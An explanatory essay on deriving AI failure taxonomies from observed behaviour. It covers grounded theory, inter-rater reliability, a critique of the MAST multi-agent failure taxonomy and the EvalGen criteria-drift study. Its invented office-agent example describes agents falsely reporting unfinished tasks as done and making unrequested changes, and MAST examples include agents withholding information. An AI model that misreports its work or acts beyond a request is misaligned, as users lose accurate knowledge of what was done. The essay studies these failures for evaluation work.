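# Building Failure Taxonomies from Observed AI Behavior

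## What it means to derive failure categories from observed behavior

A failure taxonomy is an organized list of the ways an AI system goes wrong. Each entry, called a failure mode, names and defines a recurring departure from what people wanted of the system. For example, a chatbot may invent a citation, or an agent (an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a file editor) may report an unfinished job as finished. Researchers use these lists to count failures and compare systems, and engineers use them to decide what to repair. A single accuracy figure gives engineers little help with that decision. Pi, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* that people who build AI systems also need typologies of failure and hypotheses about how failures arise.

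A team can write its list of failure categories before looking at any outputs, based on a theory of how such systems work, a company's usage policy or a law. Or it can read a sample of what the system did and form the categories from that. Social scientists call the first approach deductive coding and the second inductive coding. A code is a short label that a reader attaches to a piece of text to describe what happens in it, and a codebook is the written list of codes, with definitions, examples and rules for applying them.

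The word "coding" came from deductive research. As Kelle recounts in *The Development of Categories*, quantitative researchers chose their units (such as the paragraphs of newspaper articles) and their codes (such as approving or disapproving of the government's action) before they went through the material and counted. With the same procedure for AI, everyone knows in advance what will count as a failure, two systems can be judged against the same list, and nobody can change a definition to suit the results.

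A list of failure categories written in advance covers only what its writers thought of, and new systems fail in ways nobody listed. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls pre-defined behavioral classifiers too rigid for new tasks and new agent behavior. One of its examples is an agent that announces a change of plan and never carries it out. This failure falls between planning and execution, so a taxonomy that groups errors under one or the other has no good place for it. Domain experts had built the taxonomy that missed it inductively, from about 500 runs per benchmark, and then closed it to new categories. Any inductive taxonomy becomes a deductive one when somebody else applies it, so deriving categories from data keeps a taxonomy open to new kinds of failure only while people continue to read the data.

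Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives a more practical reason to start from the data. Ready-made metrics tend to count what is easy to count, such as tool errors that a program can find or final answers that a grader can read, and may miss the decision that made the run fail. Jarmak's early taxonomy for experimental agent runs omitted the failure modes that dominated the project's traces (a trace is the full record of one run, including messages, reasoning, tool calls and results), even though public taxonomies had related categories. The third revision, based on annotations of those traces, separated the failures along more dimensions. This is one engineer's experience, and readers can't check the counts because the published export contains no annotations. Jarmak also concedes that no controlled result shows that the bottom-up procedure improves an agent system.

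In inductive coding, the person who writes the definitions has already seen the cases, so the categories may fit that sample, and that person's reading of it, better than they fit anything else.

### Grounded theory

Grounded theory, the best-known method for inductive coding, builds categories and explanations from data through repeated coding, comparison and new sampling. The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss developed it in the 1960s while studying how hospital staff dealt with dying patients, and presented it as a general method in *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967). They thought sociologists of their day put too much effort into testing theories and too little into the earlier step of finding out which concepts matter.

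Its central operation is constant comparison, which Glaser (1965), in *The Constant Comparative Method of Qualitative Analysis*, reduced to two rules. The first is to compare each incident, while coding it, with earlier incidents under the same code. The second is to stop coding when ideas start to compete with it, and write a memo that develops the idea as far as the data will support. For example, researchers coded nurses' remarks about dying patients, such as "He was so young," as "social loss." Comparing the remarks showed that nurses saw some patients as a higher loss than others, that care tended to vary with the degree of loss, and that nurses revised their estimate as they learned more about a patient. A category therefore starts as a label on a few incidents and gains what Glaser calls properties: its degrees, conditions, consequences and links to other categories.

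The researcher also uses the comparisons to decide what to look at next. In theoretical sampling, the researcher chooses new data for what they can add to the categories rather than to represent a population. Corbin and Strauss (1990), in *Grounded Theory Research*, give the example of nurses' work. If some of it seems more intense than the rest, the researcher goes to an intensive care unit and then to home care, where the intensity should differ, and looks at what changes with it. This requires analysis to begin with the first data. According to Corbin and Strauss, collecting most of the material before analyzing it "violates the foundations of this method."

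Sampling stops at saturation. *Saturation in qualitative research* (Saunders, Sim and colleagues, 2017) quotes the original definition, in which a category is saturated when the researcher finds no more data that help develop its properties. Saunders, Sim and colleagues find three other meanings in later work: no new codes appear, the data contain enough examples of codes chosen beforehand, or interviewees start repeating what others have said. The sense about new codes is the useful one for failure taxonomies, so saturation here means the point at which further data yield no new categories. Judging that this point has been reached involves a prediction about unexamined data, and whether saturation shows that a list is complete is a separate question.

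Saturation was also a way to save work. Once Glaser had established that nurses started from a patient's age when they judged social loss, he stopped coding remarks about age because they only added bulk. He did code the exception, an 85-year-old woman whose death the nurses considered a great loss because of her "wonderful personality." Coding this way produces good categories but no usable frequencies. To say that 12 percent of runs show a particular failure, a researcher has to apply the finished codebook to every trace in a proper sample, which is deductive coding.

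Later versions divide the work into stages, of which Corbin and Strauss have three. In open coding, the analyst breaks the material into incidents, labels them and groups similar ones. For example, several things a nurse does to soothe a patient become "comfort work." In axial coding, the analyst takes one category at a time, asks under what conditions, in what context, through what actions and with what consequences it occurs, and checks the answers against the data. In selective coding, the analyst connects all the categories to a single core category, the main subject to emerge from the study. Glaser disliked using one fixed set of questions for every study and proposed theoretical coding instead. Kelle explains that in this approach the analyst has many kinds of theoretical concept at hand and uses whichever help to connect the categories. AI researchers mix the two vocabularies. Lu and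 colleagues, for instance, name their stages open, axial and theoretical.

Researchers can derive categories from data without setting aside all their prior ideas, although early talk of categories that "emerge" led some people to think otherwise. Kelle quotes a group of junior researchers who tried to approach their text without any prior ideas. They coded every marginal incident, discussed each one at length, and ended up with more data than they could get through. Glaser and Strauss had written that a researcher needs a perspective to see relevant data. Someone reading agent traces will bring notions such as "plan," "tool call" and "verification." Corbin and Strauss's safeguard is to treat every such concept as provisional and to drop it, however attractive, if it does not keep proving relevant in the data.

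The founders of grounded theory, Glaser and Strauss, disagreed about whether a second analyst should arrive at the same categories. Glaser wrote in 1965 that the method is not designed to guarantee this, since some vagueness helps in generating ideas. He also wrote that it cannot both discover a theory and test it, so testing comes later, by other means. Strauss, writing with Corbin, thought that another investigator with the same theoretical perspective and similar rules and conditions should reach the same general scheme. They counted the constant revision of hypotheses against incoming data as a kind of verification. Glaser's position seems safer for a failure taxonomy. If an analyst revises a definition until it fits every trace in the sample, the fit is guaranteed, so it is no evidence that the definition will work on other traces.

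Studies of AI failures often use only some of grounded theory's procedures. Corbin and Strauss warned against calling such work grounded theory, and Glaser, in *Remodeling Grounded Theory*, complained of "cherry picking." A team that reads a fixed batch of traces, groups its notes and stops at a list has done something closer to thematic analysis, the search for recurring patterns, or themes, across a set of texts. The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, in *Conceptual and design thinking for thematic analysis*, describe it as more of a technique than grounded theory is, and not tied to any one theory. It doesn't require theoretical sampling or a final explanation. According to Braun and Clarke's *Can I use TA?*, some versions prioritize accurate and reliable coding, while their own treats the subjectivity of interpretation as inescapable. A taxonomy that other people are supposed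 to apply has to prioritize reliability, even if its creators agree with Braun and Clarke about subjectivity.

A plain list of failure categories is an acceptable result. Pi and colleagues separate describing, categorizing, interpreting and theorizing, and hold that each needs its own standard. They would judge categories mainly by coherence and coverage, and they warn against mistaking a good set of themes for an account of the mechanism.

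### A worked example

Suppose an agent runs office errands and a researcher reads five of its traces, writing a free-text note on each. The case is invented.

| Trace | What happens | Note |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user wants a meeting room on Tuesday at ten. The booking tool returns an error. The agent replies that it has reserved the room. | claims a booking that failed |
| 2 | The user wants the total of nine March invoices. One file returns an error. The agent adds up eight and calls the sum the March total. | leaves out a file, presents total as full |
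| 3 | The user wants a meeting moved to Thursday. The agent moves it, cancels another meeting that clashes, and replies that the meeting is now on Thursday. | cancels something nobody mentioned |
| 4 | The user wants a misspelled name corrected in a contract. The agent corrects it, rewords two clauses, and replies that the name is now right. | edits beyond the request |
| 5 | The user wants a report sent to the whole team. Two addresses return errors. The agent replies that everyone has the report. | says all got it, two did not |

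The notes are open codes, still close to the events. The researcher compares them and sorts the traces into two groups. Traces 1, 2 and 5 go under "false report of completion," defined as a case where a tool returns an error and the agent's final message presents the task as complete. Traces 3 and 4 go under "action beyond the request," where the agent changes something the user did not ask it to change.

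In a sixth trace, the user asks the agent to check every link in a newsletter and then send it. The agent sends the newsletter without opening any of the links and replies that they all work. No tool returned an error, so this doesn't meet the definition of a false report of completion, though it plainly resembles one. The researcher rereads traces 1, 2 and 5 and notices that the tool errors in them were incidental. In all four traces, the agent's final message contradicts the record. The researcher changes the definition to "the agent's final message presents something as done that, according to the trace, did not happen."

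The researcher then has to reread the earlier traces under the new wording. Traces 1, 2 and 5 still belong. Trace 3 is unclear in a way it wasn't under the old wording, because what the reply says is true but it doesn't mention the canceled meeting. The researcher decides that not mentioning an extra action does not count as a false report, adds that rule to the codebook, and writes a memo explaining why.

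The researcher could also reasonably have handled the sixth trace by leaving the definition alone and opening a third category for skipped checks. An engineer might prefer that, since getting a system to pass on an error message takes a different repair from getting it to carry out a check. Changing the definition gives one category with four cases, while adding a category gives two, with three cases and one. The traces don't determine which choice is right, and the researcher makes it after seeing how the cases group.

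The work so far is open coding with constant comparison. In axial coding, the researcher would examine when false reports occur and whether they become more common when the failure comes late in a long task. For theoretical sampling, the researcher would look for runs in which a tool failed and the agent told the user. In selective coding, one candidate for the core category would be that the user cannot learn from the reply what the agent did. This is true of all six traces, including traces 3 and 4, which the two-category list places elsewhere.

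A real study needs far more than six traces. Jarmak repeats practitioners' recommendation of at least a hundred, but notes that nobody has measured whether that is the right number. Jarmak also suggests grouping the notes into roughly five to ten themes. The sample should also include runs that look successful, because a taxonomy built only from runs that an existing test marked as failed will miss the failures that test misses. In the example, trace 6 would pass any test that checked only whether the newsletter went out.

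### Reliability, validity and coverage

Once the codebook exists, three things can be wrong with it, and a good result on one of them says little about the others.

Reliability is whether different raters apply a category in the same way. Take the revised "false report of completion" and give 100 new traces to two raters who work separately. Both flag the same 8 traces. Each flags a further 3 that the other does not, and neither flags the remaining 86. They agree on 94 traces out of 100, which sounds excellent. But each rater flagged only 11 traces, and two people who seldom flag anything will agree most of the time whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, subtracts the agreement one would expect from chance:

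$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.94, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater flagged traces at random at their own rate, which was 0.11 for both. Both would then flag a trace with probability 0.11 × 0.11 = 0.0121, and both would pass over it with probability 0.89 × 0.89 = 0.7921, so $p_e$ is 0.8042. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.8042) / (1 − 0.8042), or about 0.69. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level, so the raters achieved a little over two thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance. Agreement also looks weaker among the 14 traces that at least one rater flagged, where the raters agreed on 8.

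Whether 0.69 is good depends on the scale used. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a medical study, compares two common scales and finds that 0.69 is "substantial" under Landis and Koch's but "moderate" under McHugh's stricter one. Landis and Koch themselves called their cut-offs arbitrary, according to *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*. The table of counts behind the value is therefore more informative than the adjective in a paper's abstract.

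Kappa also drops sharply when nearly all the cases get the same label. Jarmak gives an example with 90 percent raw agreement and a kappa of about 0.44. If two graders pass everything, they agree completely, but their kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports 97 percent agreement among eight raters on one item of a hospital checklist, with a kappa of only 0.027 (Fleiss' version, for more than two raters), because almost every answer was the same. Rare failure modes produce this kind of data, so a low kappa on a rare category may mean that the definition is poor, or only that the sample held too few cases to tell. Finding out which requires more traces that contain the failure.

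Disagreement between raters is useful while the codebook can still be revised. If two competent raters repeatedly disagree over whether the same cases are "planning" or "retrieval" failures, Jarmak takes this as evidence about the definitions, which may depend on something the trace does not record. The remedy is to revise the definitions and keep the original labels so that readers can see the change. The old kappa no longer applies after the revision, because it measured agreement under the old definitions.

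A category is valid if it picks out what its name describes. If "false report of completion" were renamed "deceiving the user" but its definition stayed the same, the two raters would flag the same traces and kappa would still be 0.69, but the name would now imply intent, which neither rater examined. Naming categories after causes carries a similar risk. Jarmak discusses a taxonomy of 41 failure modes, arranged by where in the system a fault originates, on which the best of four automated judges reached a kappa of 0.76 against human labels. That is decent evidence that the labels are reproducible, but it doesn't show that the faults originated where the labels put them, because a person and a model can read the same misleading trace in the same way.

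For categories that name a cause, Jarmak proposes a check that doesn't depend on agreement. The analyst finds the earliest step that went wrong and asks whether the later failure could still have happened by the same path if that step had been correct and everything before it unchanged. If it could, the step was probably a symptom, or the trace shows too little to decide, and in that case the label should be "unresolved."

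Coverage is the share of observed failures that fit some category in the taxonomy. Two raters can apply both categories of the office example correctly and still have nowhere to put a run in which the agent emails a salary list to a customer who had asked for a price list. Kappa does not measure this gap, because both raters correctly leave the trace unflagged, which counts as agreement. Coverage is also easy to inflate. A category called "other" brings it to 100 percent, and a vague category raises it nearly as much but less visibly. Lu and colleagues found that the label "inefficient plan" in one human-made taxonomy covered an agent's habit of switching rapidly between paging through results and starting over, along with several unrelated kinds of waste that need different fixes. Coverage is informative only if the definitions are narrow enough that a failure could fall outside them.

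## The MAST taxonomy of multi-agent system failures

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, lists 14 ways that teams of AI agents fail. In a multi-agent system, several language-model agents take different roles and work on a task by sending each other messages. ChatDev, for example, imitates a software company whose chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester are all language models. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) wrote *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* to explain why these teams often do hardly better than a single agent. Across the first five systems they studied, failure rates on benchmark tasks ranged from 15 to 87 percent.

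### From traces to categories

The five systems differed in purpose and organization. MetaGPT and ChatDev write new programs, HyperAgent repairs bugs in existing ones, and AG2, as the team used it, solves math problems through a conversation between agents. The team built the fifth system on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, with one agent per app and a supervisor. Cemri and colleagues call this selection theoretical sampling, but they mostly describe choosing systems for variety, not to follow up questions that had already arisen from the categories.

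According to the final version of the paper, six experts read about 150 traces, and each spent over 20 hours on the work. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines. If each expert spent close to 20 hours, they had about 48 minutes per trace, or less if they read any of the same traces, so they must have skimmed a lot. They used open coding, constant comparison and memos until they judged they had reached saturation. They then grouped the codes into failure modes and the modes into categories. The first version doesn't report the number of new codes per trace, so readers cannot check the claim of saturation.

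Three annotators then tested whether they could apply the taxonomy consistently. In the first round, they separately labeled five traces and agreed poorly on which failures each contained (Cohen's kappa of 0.24), even though the team had stopped finding new kinds of failure. They discussed the traces and rewrote, split, merged, added and deleted modes until they agreed about every mode in all five. In the second round, they labeled five new traces, one from each system, and kappa rose to 0.92. A third round with five more traces gave 0.84. The paper's headline figure of 0.88 is the average of the last two rounds.

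One diagram in the first version shows what looks like an earlier draft of the taxonomy, with 15 modes. It includes "inefficient sequential execution" and "disruptive backtracking," which are not in the final list, and lacks "loss of conversation history," which is. The draft also divides checking failures differently. It has one mode for weak verification and another for "no or incorrect verification," whereas the final list combines missing and incomplete checks and makes incorrect checks a separate mode. Both divisions are sensible, but they would give different counts for the same traces.

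### The fourteen modes

The table gives the modes in their final form, with definitions shortened from the paper's. The percentages come from the final version's 1,642 traces.

| Failure mode | What happens | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| **System design issues** | | **44.2%** |
| 1.1 Disobey task specification | The system breaks a stated requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| 1.2 Disobey role specification | An agent steps outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
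| 1.3 Step repetition | Agents redo finished steps for no reason | 15.7% |
| 1.4 Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent messages and returns to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | Agents don't recognize that they should stop | 12.4% |
| **Inter-agent misalignment** | | **32.35%** |
| 2.1 Conversation reset | The dialogue restarts without cause | 2.2% |
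| 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
| 2.3 Task derailment | Agents drift from the task | 7.4% |
| 2.4 Information withholding | An agent doesn't pass on something another agent needs | 0.85% |
| 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards another's contribution | 1.9% |
| 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action doesn't follow from its reasoning | 13.2% |
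| **Task verification** | | **23.5%** |
| 3.1 Premature termination | Work ends before the goal is met | 6.2% |
| 3.2 No or incomplete verification | Agents skip all or part of the checking | 8.2% |
| 3.3 Incorrect verification | Agents check, but badly | 9.1% |

These percentages are shares of all the failures found, and one trace can contain several failures, so the 15.7 percent figure for step repetition is not the share of runs in which agents repeated steps. The first version had 151 traces, and its percentages fit a total of 382 failure labels, or about 2.5 per trace.

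An AppWorld trace from Cemri and colleagues illustrates information withholding. The supervisor tells the agent in charge of the phone app to log in using an email address as the username. The phone agent reads the app's documentation, which gives the phone number as the username, but tries the email address anyway and gets an error. It then tells the supervisor only that the credentials were wrong and asks for the correct ones. After a few more exchanges, the supervisor marks the task as failed. The exchange also illustrates failure to ask for clarification, because the supervisor never asks what the login requires.

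Reasoning-action mismatch is far more common. The paper's example comes from HyperAgent, where an agent called the Navigator searches the code and reports to a Planner. The task is to fix pylint, a program that checks Python code, so that an unknown option produces a readable message instead of a raw error dump. In its reasoning, the Navigator finds the function responsible and drafts a fix. Its message to the Planner names the file and the function but leaves out the fix, so the Planner then investigates how to change the error handling.

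This also meets the paper's definition of information withholding, since the Navigator had an insight that would have affected the Planner's decisions. In another HyperAgent trace, the Navigator finds a possible fix for a bug in the plotting library matplotlib but doesn't share it. The labels for that trace are information withholding and disobeying the role specification. In a third trace, the Navigator again keeps a proposed solution to itself, but the labels are step repetition, conversation reset and disobeying the role specification. These lists of labels may be incomplete, because they accompany illustrations. Still, the definitions don't include a rule for choosing among these modes, and the choice affects the results. If a tenth of the reasoning-action mismatches also counted as information withholding, the count for withholding would more than double.

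The first version also reports correlations between the modes. Conversation reset and information withholding have a correlation of 0.95, although the first means that a dialogue starts over and the second that an agent doesn't share information. One failure may lead to the other, or the labels may not separate them well. Cemri and colleagues pointed instead to the correlations between the three broad categories, which range from 0.43 to 0.52, and took these moderate values as a sign that the classification was reasonable. Correlations between modes are lower in the final version.

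### What a kappa of 0.88 measures

The score comes from ten traces. In each round, each annotator marked 14 modes as present or absent in five traces, making 70 judgments, most of them "absent." At 2.5 failures per trace, a round would contain about 13 failures. In a sample like that, two more disagreements lower kappa by roughly 0.09, about the gap between the second and third rounds.

Rare modes barely affect the score. Five of the 14 modes each make up less than 3 percent of the failures, so ten traces would contain, on average, less than one case of each. The score supports the taxonomy as a whole, and especially the common modes, but it is not evidence that annotators can apply every definition.

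The annotators had also written the definitions. Before the second round they had argued through every mode on five traces, and they probably developed shared habits that the written definitions don't contain. A kappa of 0.92 shows that these three people could agree after that discussion, but not how well other people would agree using only the codebook. As an important precaution, the team scored each round on new traces, so the definitions were not fitted to the cases that produced the 0.88.

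The best reply to these doubts is a later test on OpenManus and Magentic-One, two systems that weren't used to develop the categories. The final version of the paper reports a kappa of 0.79 for this test. That is a modest drop, and it is evidence that the definitions aren't specific to the first five systems. But the final version has human labels for only 21 traces, 15 of them from the three earlier rounds, so this test probably used about six. The raters were apparently the same kind as before, since the paper describes none from outside the project.

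All these scores concern whether a trace contains a failure. Finding the step that caused a run to fail is a separate task, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that human experts who attempted it disagreed.

### The LLM annotator

The 1,642 traces were too many and too long to label by hand, so Cemri and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model label them. The prompt defined the 14 failure modes. They compared o1's labels with the human ones, first without examples of the modes in the prompt and then with them.

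| | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, definitions only | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| o1, definitions and examples | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Accuracy is the least useful of these columns, since the figures together imply that about 84 percent of the human judgments were "absent." With examples, o1 found about three quarters of the failures that the humans had marked (recall), and about one in six of the failures it marked was wrong by the human standard (precision). The examples helped a great deal, which suggests that the written definitions alone are not detailed enough, at least for this model.

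The comparison was again small. The first version describes it in one place as covering ten traces and in another as using the third round, which had five. The comparison also pools all the modes, so it doesn't show whether o1's errors are spread evenly across them. If they are, the shares in the table of modes are roughly right, even though individual labels are often wrong. If o1 mostly misses one or two modes, the shares are off, and there are too few traces to tell which modes it misses.

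The choice of model may also affect the labels. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing multi-agent systems, had three additional models judge the same final responses against the correct answers, and found that they could disagree on the finer failure labels even when given identical definitions. The models did not read full traces or use MAST's modes, so the result doesn't measure MAST's error. But it is a reason to label a sample with a second model before treating a gap of two or three percentage points between modes as real.

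### How the taxonomy changed between versions

Both the taxonomy and the percentages changed over several versions of the paper. It began as a workshop paper, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, with four annotators and 18 failure modes in four categories. The taxonomy was named MASFT in the first full version and renamed MAST in the second.

| | Workshop paper | First version | Second version | Final version |
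|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Material | over 150 tasks | 151 traces | over 200 traces | 1,642 traces |
| Modes and categories | 18 in 4 | 14 in 3 | 14 in 3 | 14 in 3 |
| First category | Specification ambiguities and misalignment | Specification and system design failures, 37.2% | Specification issues, 41.8% | System design issues, 44.2% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | (divided differently) | 31.4% | 36.9% | 32.35% |
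| Task verification | (weak verification and quality control) | 31.4% | 21.3% | 23.5% |

Largely the same group worked from much the same evidence for the workshop paper and the first version, but produced different lists of failures. The first version dropped the category "Organizational breakdowns" and had four fewer modes. The workshop abstract gives no percentages, so it is unknown how much these changes affected them.

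The 14 definitions stayed the same from the first version to the final one, but the data changed. New data can shift each category's share of failures even if no system gets better or worse. Cemri and colleagues note that AG2 had relatively few failures between agents and ChatDev had relatively few verification failures, so adding more runs of either would change the overall shares. The published abstract lists coding, math and general agent tasks in the final dataset, and models from GPT-4 and Claude 3 to Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, and the shares may be different for systems built on them.

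Yet new data can't easily explain the largest change, the fall in verification failures from 31.4 to 21.3 percent between the first and second versions. The first version's percentages imply about 120 verification failures among 382 failures. If the second version kept those traces and labels and added some 60 traces, the share could fall to 21.3 percent only if the new traces contained about 180 failures, none of them verification failures. It seems more likely that the labels on the old traces also changed, perhaps because the team revised the annotator's prompt or examples. The final version had about eight times as many traces as the second, but no category changed by more than five points.

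Relabeling the original 151 traces with the final annotator would show how much of the change in shares after the first version came from the labeling, but no version reports this comparison. The published definitions explain none of the change, so it came from some mixture of new traces and new labels.

Recent papers cite figures from different versions of the MAST paper. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites the second version's shares, months after the final version appeared. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a study of agents that investigate faults in computer systems, lists the final version's shares mode by mode but describes them as rates across its own traces. These are probably MAST's numbers, because two different collections of traces are very unlikely to agree to a tenth of a percent on so many modes.

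### Do the categories identify causes?

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two of the systems. In ChatDev traces, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive before they had covered all the requirements. The team rewrote the role prompts so that only the superior agent could end a conversation, and told the verifying agent to look for task-specific edge cases. Separately, they turned ChatDev's one-way process into a loop that ends only when the chief technology officer confirms that the program satisfies every review, or after a maximum number of rounds.

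They tested both changes on 32 small programming tasks, such as a two-player chess game and a body-mass calculator. ChatDev's successes rose from 8 tasks (25.0 percent) to 11 (34.4 percent) with the new prompts and to 13 (40.6 percent) with the loop. The paper reports no repeated runs for ChatDev. Even if the loop had no effect, a difference of five tasks would occur by chance between a fifth and a third of the time, depending on the statistical test. ChatDev's failure traces also came from this set of tasks, so the team tested its fixes on the kind of tasks it had used to identify the failures. On HumanEval, OpenAI's benchmark of short programming problems, where ChatDev already solved 89.6 percent, the gains were 0.7 and 1.9 points.

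The AG2 experiment provided stronger evidence because it used 200 math problems and six repetitions. A better prompt with a verification section raised accuracy by about five points with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Splitting the work among a problem solver, a coder and a verifier raised accuracy by a similar amount with GPT-4o but made no clear difference with GPT-4.

These results make it plausible that reading failures closely leads engineers to useful changes. They are weaker evidence about whether the categories identify causes. ChatDev's loop might have helped because agents had been skipping checks, as the verification modes imply, or because it gave them more attempts at each program. To tell these apart, one could give the original ChatDev the same number of extra attempts without the added review. To test the taxonomy itself, one could compare engineers who use it with engineers who spend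 the same time on the same traces without it.

Nineteen of the 32 tasks still failed with the better of the two changes. Cemri and colleagues took the remaining failures as a sign of fundamental flaws in how people design multi-agent systems, and conjectured that better language models alone would not remove them. But the failures could equally mean that the changes were too weak or that the models weren't good enough at programming.

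The category names also emphasize design. The same five modes have appeared under "specification and system design failures," "specification issues" and "system design issues," and each name suggests a somewhat different fix. But the definition of "disobey task specification" covers a system that receives a requirement and violates it. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for a chess game that accepts standard chess notation, and ChatDev produces one that takes pairs of coordinates. The cause might be the prompt, the way the agents pass requirements along or the model's ability to follow instructions, and the trace doesn't show which. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* says MAST focuses on design-time failures such as ambiguous prompts. That fits the original description of the category, which mentions unclear task specifications, but none of the five modes is defined as an ambiguous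 prompt.

"Task verification" has a similar difficulty, which Cemri and colleagues discuss. A perfect verifier would catch every failure before the user saw it, so one could blame every failure on verification. They treated the verifier as a last line of defense and looked at earlier problems too. An engineer deciding where to add a safeguard might reasonably count every failure as a verification failure instead, and would get a very different percentage from the same traces.

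The team also noticed agents repeating text but left this out of the taxonomy because a single language model working alone does it too. The final version states more generally that the taxonomy favors failures that better system design can fix. This is a sensible choice for a tool meant to help engineers. However, the 44 percent of failures classed as "system design issues" can't be evidence that design causes most failures in multi-agent systems, because the team favored failures of that kind before counting them.

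Cemri and colleagues don't claim the list is exhaustive, and later work has found failures outside it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Its taxonomy includes several failure modes that MAST lacks, such as "undiscovered capability." It does not include step repetition, loss of conversation history or conversation reset, because those apply only to agents that share a single process, as the agents in MAST's original systems did.

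## How grading outputs changes the criteria: the EvalGen study

The MAST annotators rewrote their definitions after trying to apply them and disagreeing. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) saw the same kind of change in people working alone. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, they used the term "criteria drift" for the way grading outputs changes the grader's standards. They described a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading.

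They came across this while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic tests for the outputs of a language model.

### The EvalGen tool

A developer who runs one prompt on thousands of inputs can't read every output, so automatic tests have to do most of the checking. Some tests are short programs that, for example, count words. Others use a prompt to have a second language model judge qualities such as conciseness, and that model makes mistakes too. EvalGen compares both kinds of test with the developer's judgment.

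GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria in plain language. The developer can edit or delete these and add others. GPT-4 then writes several candidate tests for each criterion. While EvalGen runs the tests on the outputs, the developer grades some of the outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A thumbs-up counts as a pass on every criterion, so a candidate test that fails a thumbs-up output ranks lower. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches the grades. Developers can also choose to grade at least five outputs before they see any criteria.

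At the end, a "report card" shows how well the chosen tests match the grades. It gives the share of bad outputs that the tests caught, $c$, and the share of good outputs that they wrongly failed, $f$. (The paper calls $c$ "coverage," but it concerns tests and has nothing to do with how many kinds of failure a taxonomy can express.) The published alignment scores are the harmonic mean of $c$ and $1-f$:

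$$A = \frac{2c(1-f)}{c + (1-f)}$$

Shankar and colleagues tried this on 100 product descriptions, which two of them had graded by hand. With 16 of those grades, EvalGen chose four tests that caught 73 percent of the bad descriptions and wrongly failed 39 percent of the good ones, so $A$ is about 0.66. SPADE, an earlier tool that takes no human input on the criteria, used nine tests and caught 49 percent of the bad descriptions. On a second task, extracting facts from doctor-patient calls without revealing personal information, both tools caught only a third of the bad outputs.

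The alignment score uses the developer's grades as the fixed standard. If the developer's idea of a good output changes halfway through grading, the score compares the tests with a mixture of two standards.

### What the nine practitioners did

Shankar and colleagues recruited nine people through a Twitter post, all with experience building products on language models. The researchers gave them a task in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had to name up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, in each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence, without extracting hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes to produce a set of tests they liked while thinking aloud. Three changed the prompt, and one of those switched to a different task. The researchers analyzed the transcripts and their notes with open and axial coding, so criteria drift is itself a category derived from inductive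 coding.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new type of bad output. EvalGen made this awkward because they had to finish the current round and start another. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for instance, required extracted entities to be proper nouns. At first they failed any output containing an entity that wasn't one. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

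The rule about hashtags caused a different problem. When a tweet contained "#Nike", the model sometimes dropped the symbol and listed "Nike" as an entity. One participant hadn't considered whether that was acceptable and remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another decided that Nike should not appear at all, while a third wanted it listed without the symbol. EvalGen gave both of them the same test, which looked for the "#" character and matched only the third participant's grades. A failure taxonomy can hide this sort of disagreement if two people accept the same short definition but interpret it differently.

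Several participants went back and changed earlier grades. One participant instead kept new grades consistent with the old ones, twice giving a thumbs-down to an output that seemed fine. That keeps the grades uniform, but they no longer reflect what the grader thinks.

Grading outputs before choosing criteria helped, but it did not stop the criteria from drifting. The two participants who worked in this order found it very useful, and one of them discovered rules that weren't in the prompt. That participant was also among the five who went on to add and reinterpret criteria. Another participant, who had started from GPT-4's suggestions, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

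### Can anyone fix the criteria beforehand?

Shankar and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully determine the criteria before people have judged some outputs. They doubted that the criteria would have settled if participants had worked for an hour or two instead of 40 minutes, because participants had adapted their criteria to this model's behavior, and a new model or an edited prompt would produce different behavior. They compared this to how teachers revise a marking scheme as they see more students' work, and to how courts keep testing the meaning of a rule against new cases.

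The study is good evidence that drift occurs, and quickly, but much weaker evidence that it is unavoidable. The participants had first seen the task a few minutes earlier, and most of them began with criteria that GPT-4 had suggested. Someone who had handled complaints about such a product for a year might start with criteria that hardly change. Criteria that depend on the outputs may also settle eventually. In grounded theory, the categories depend on the data from the start, and analysts still expect to reach saturation. A longer study could test this by counting how many criteria change in each successive batch of 50 outputs while the model and prompt stay the same. If the count fell to nearly zero, the criteria would have settled for that system.

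The word "completely" also makes the conclusion easier to defend but less important, because a list written in advance could omit one criterion in ten and still be very useful.

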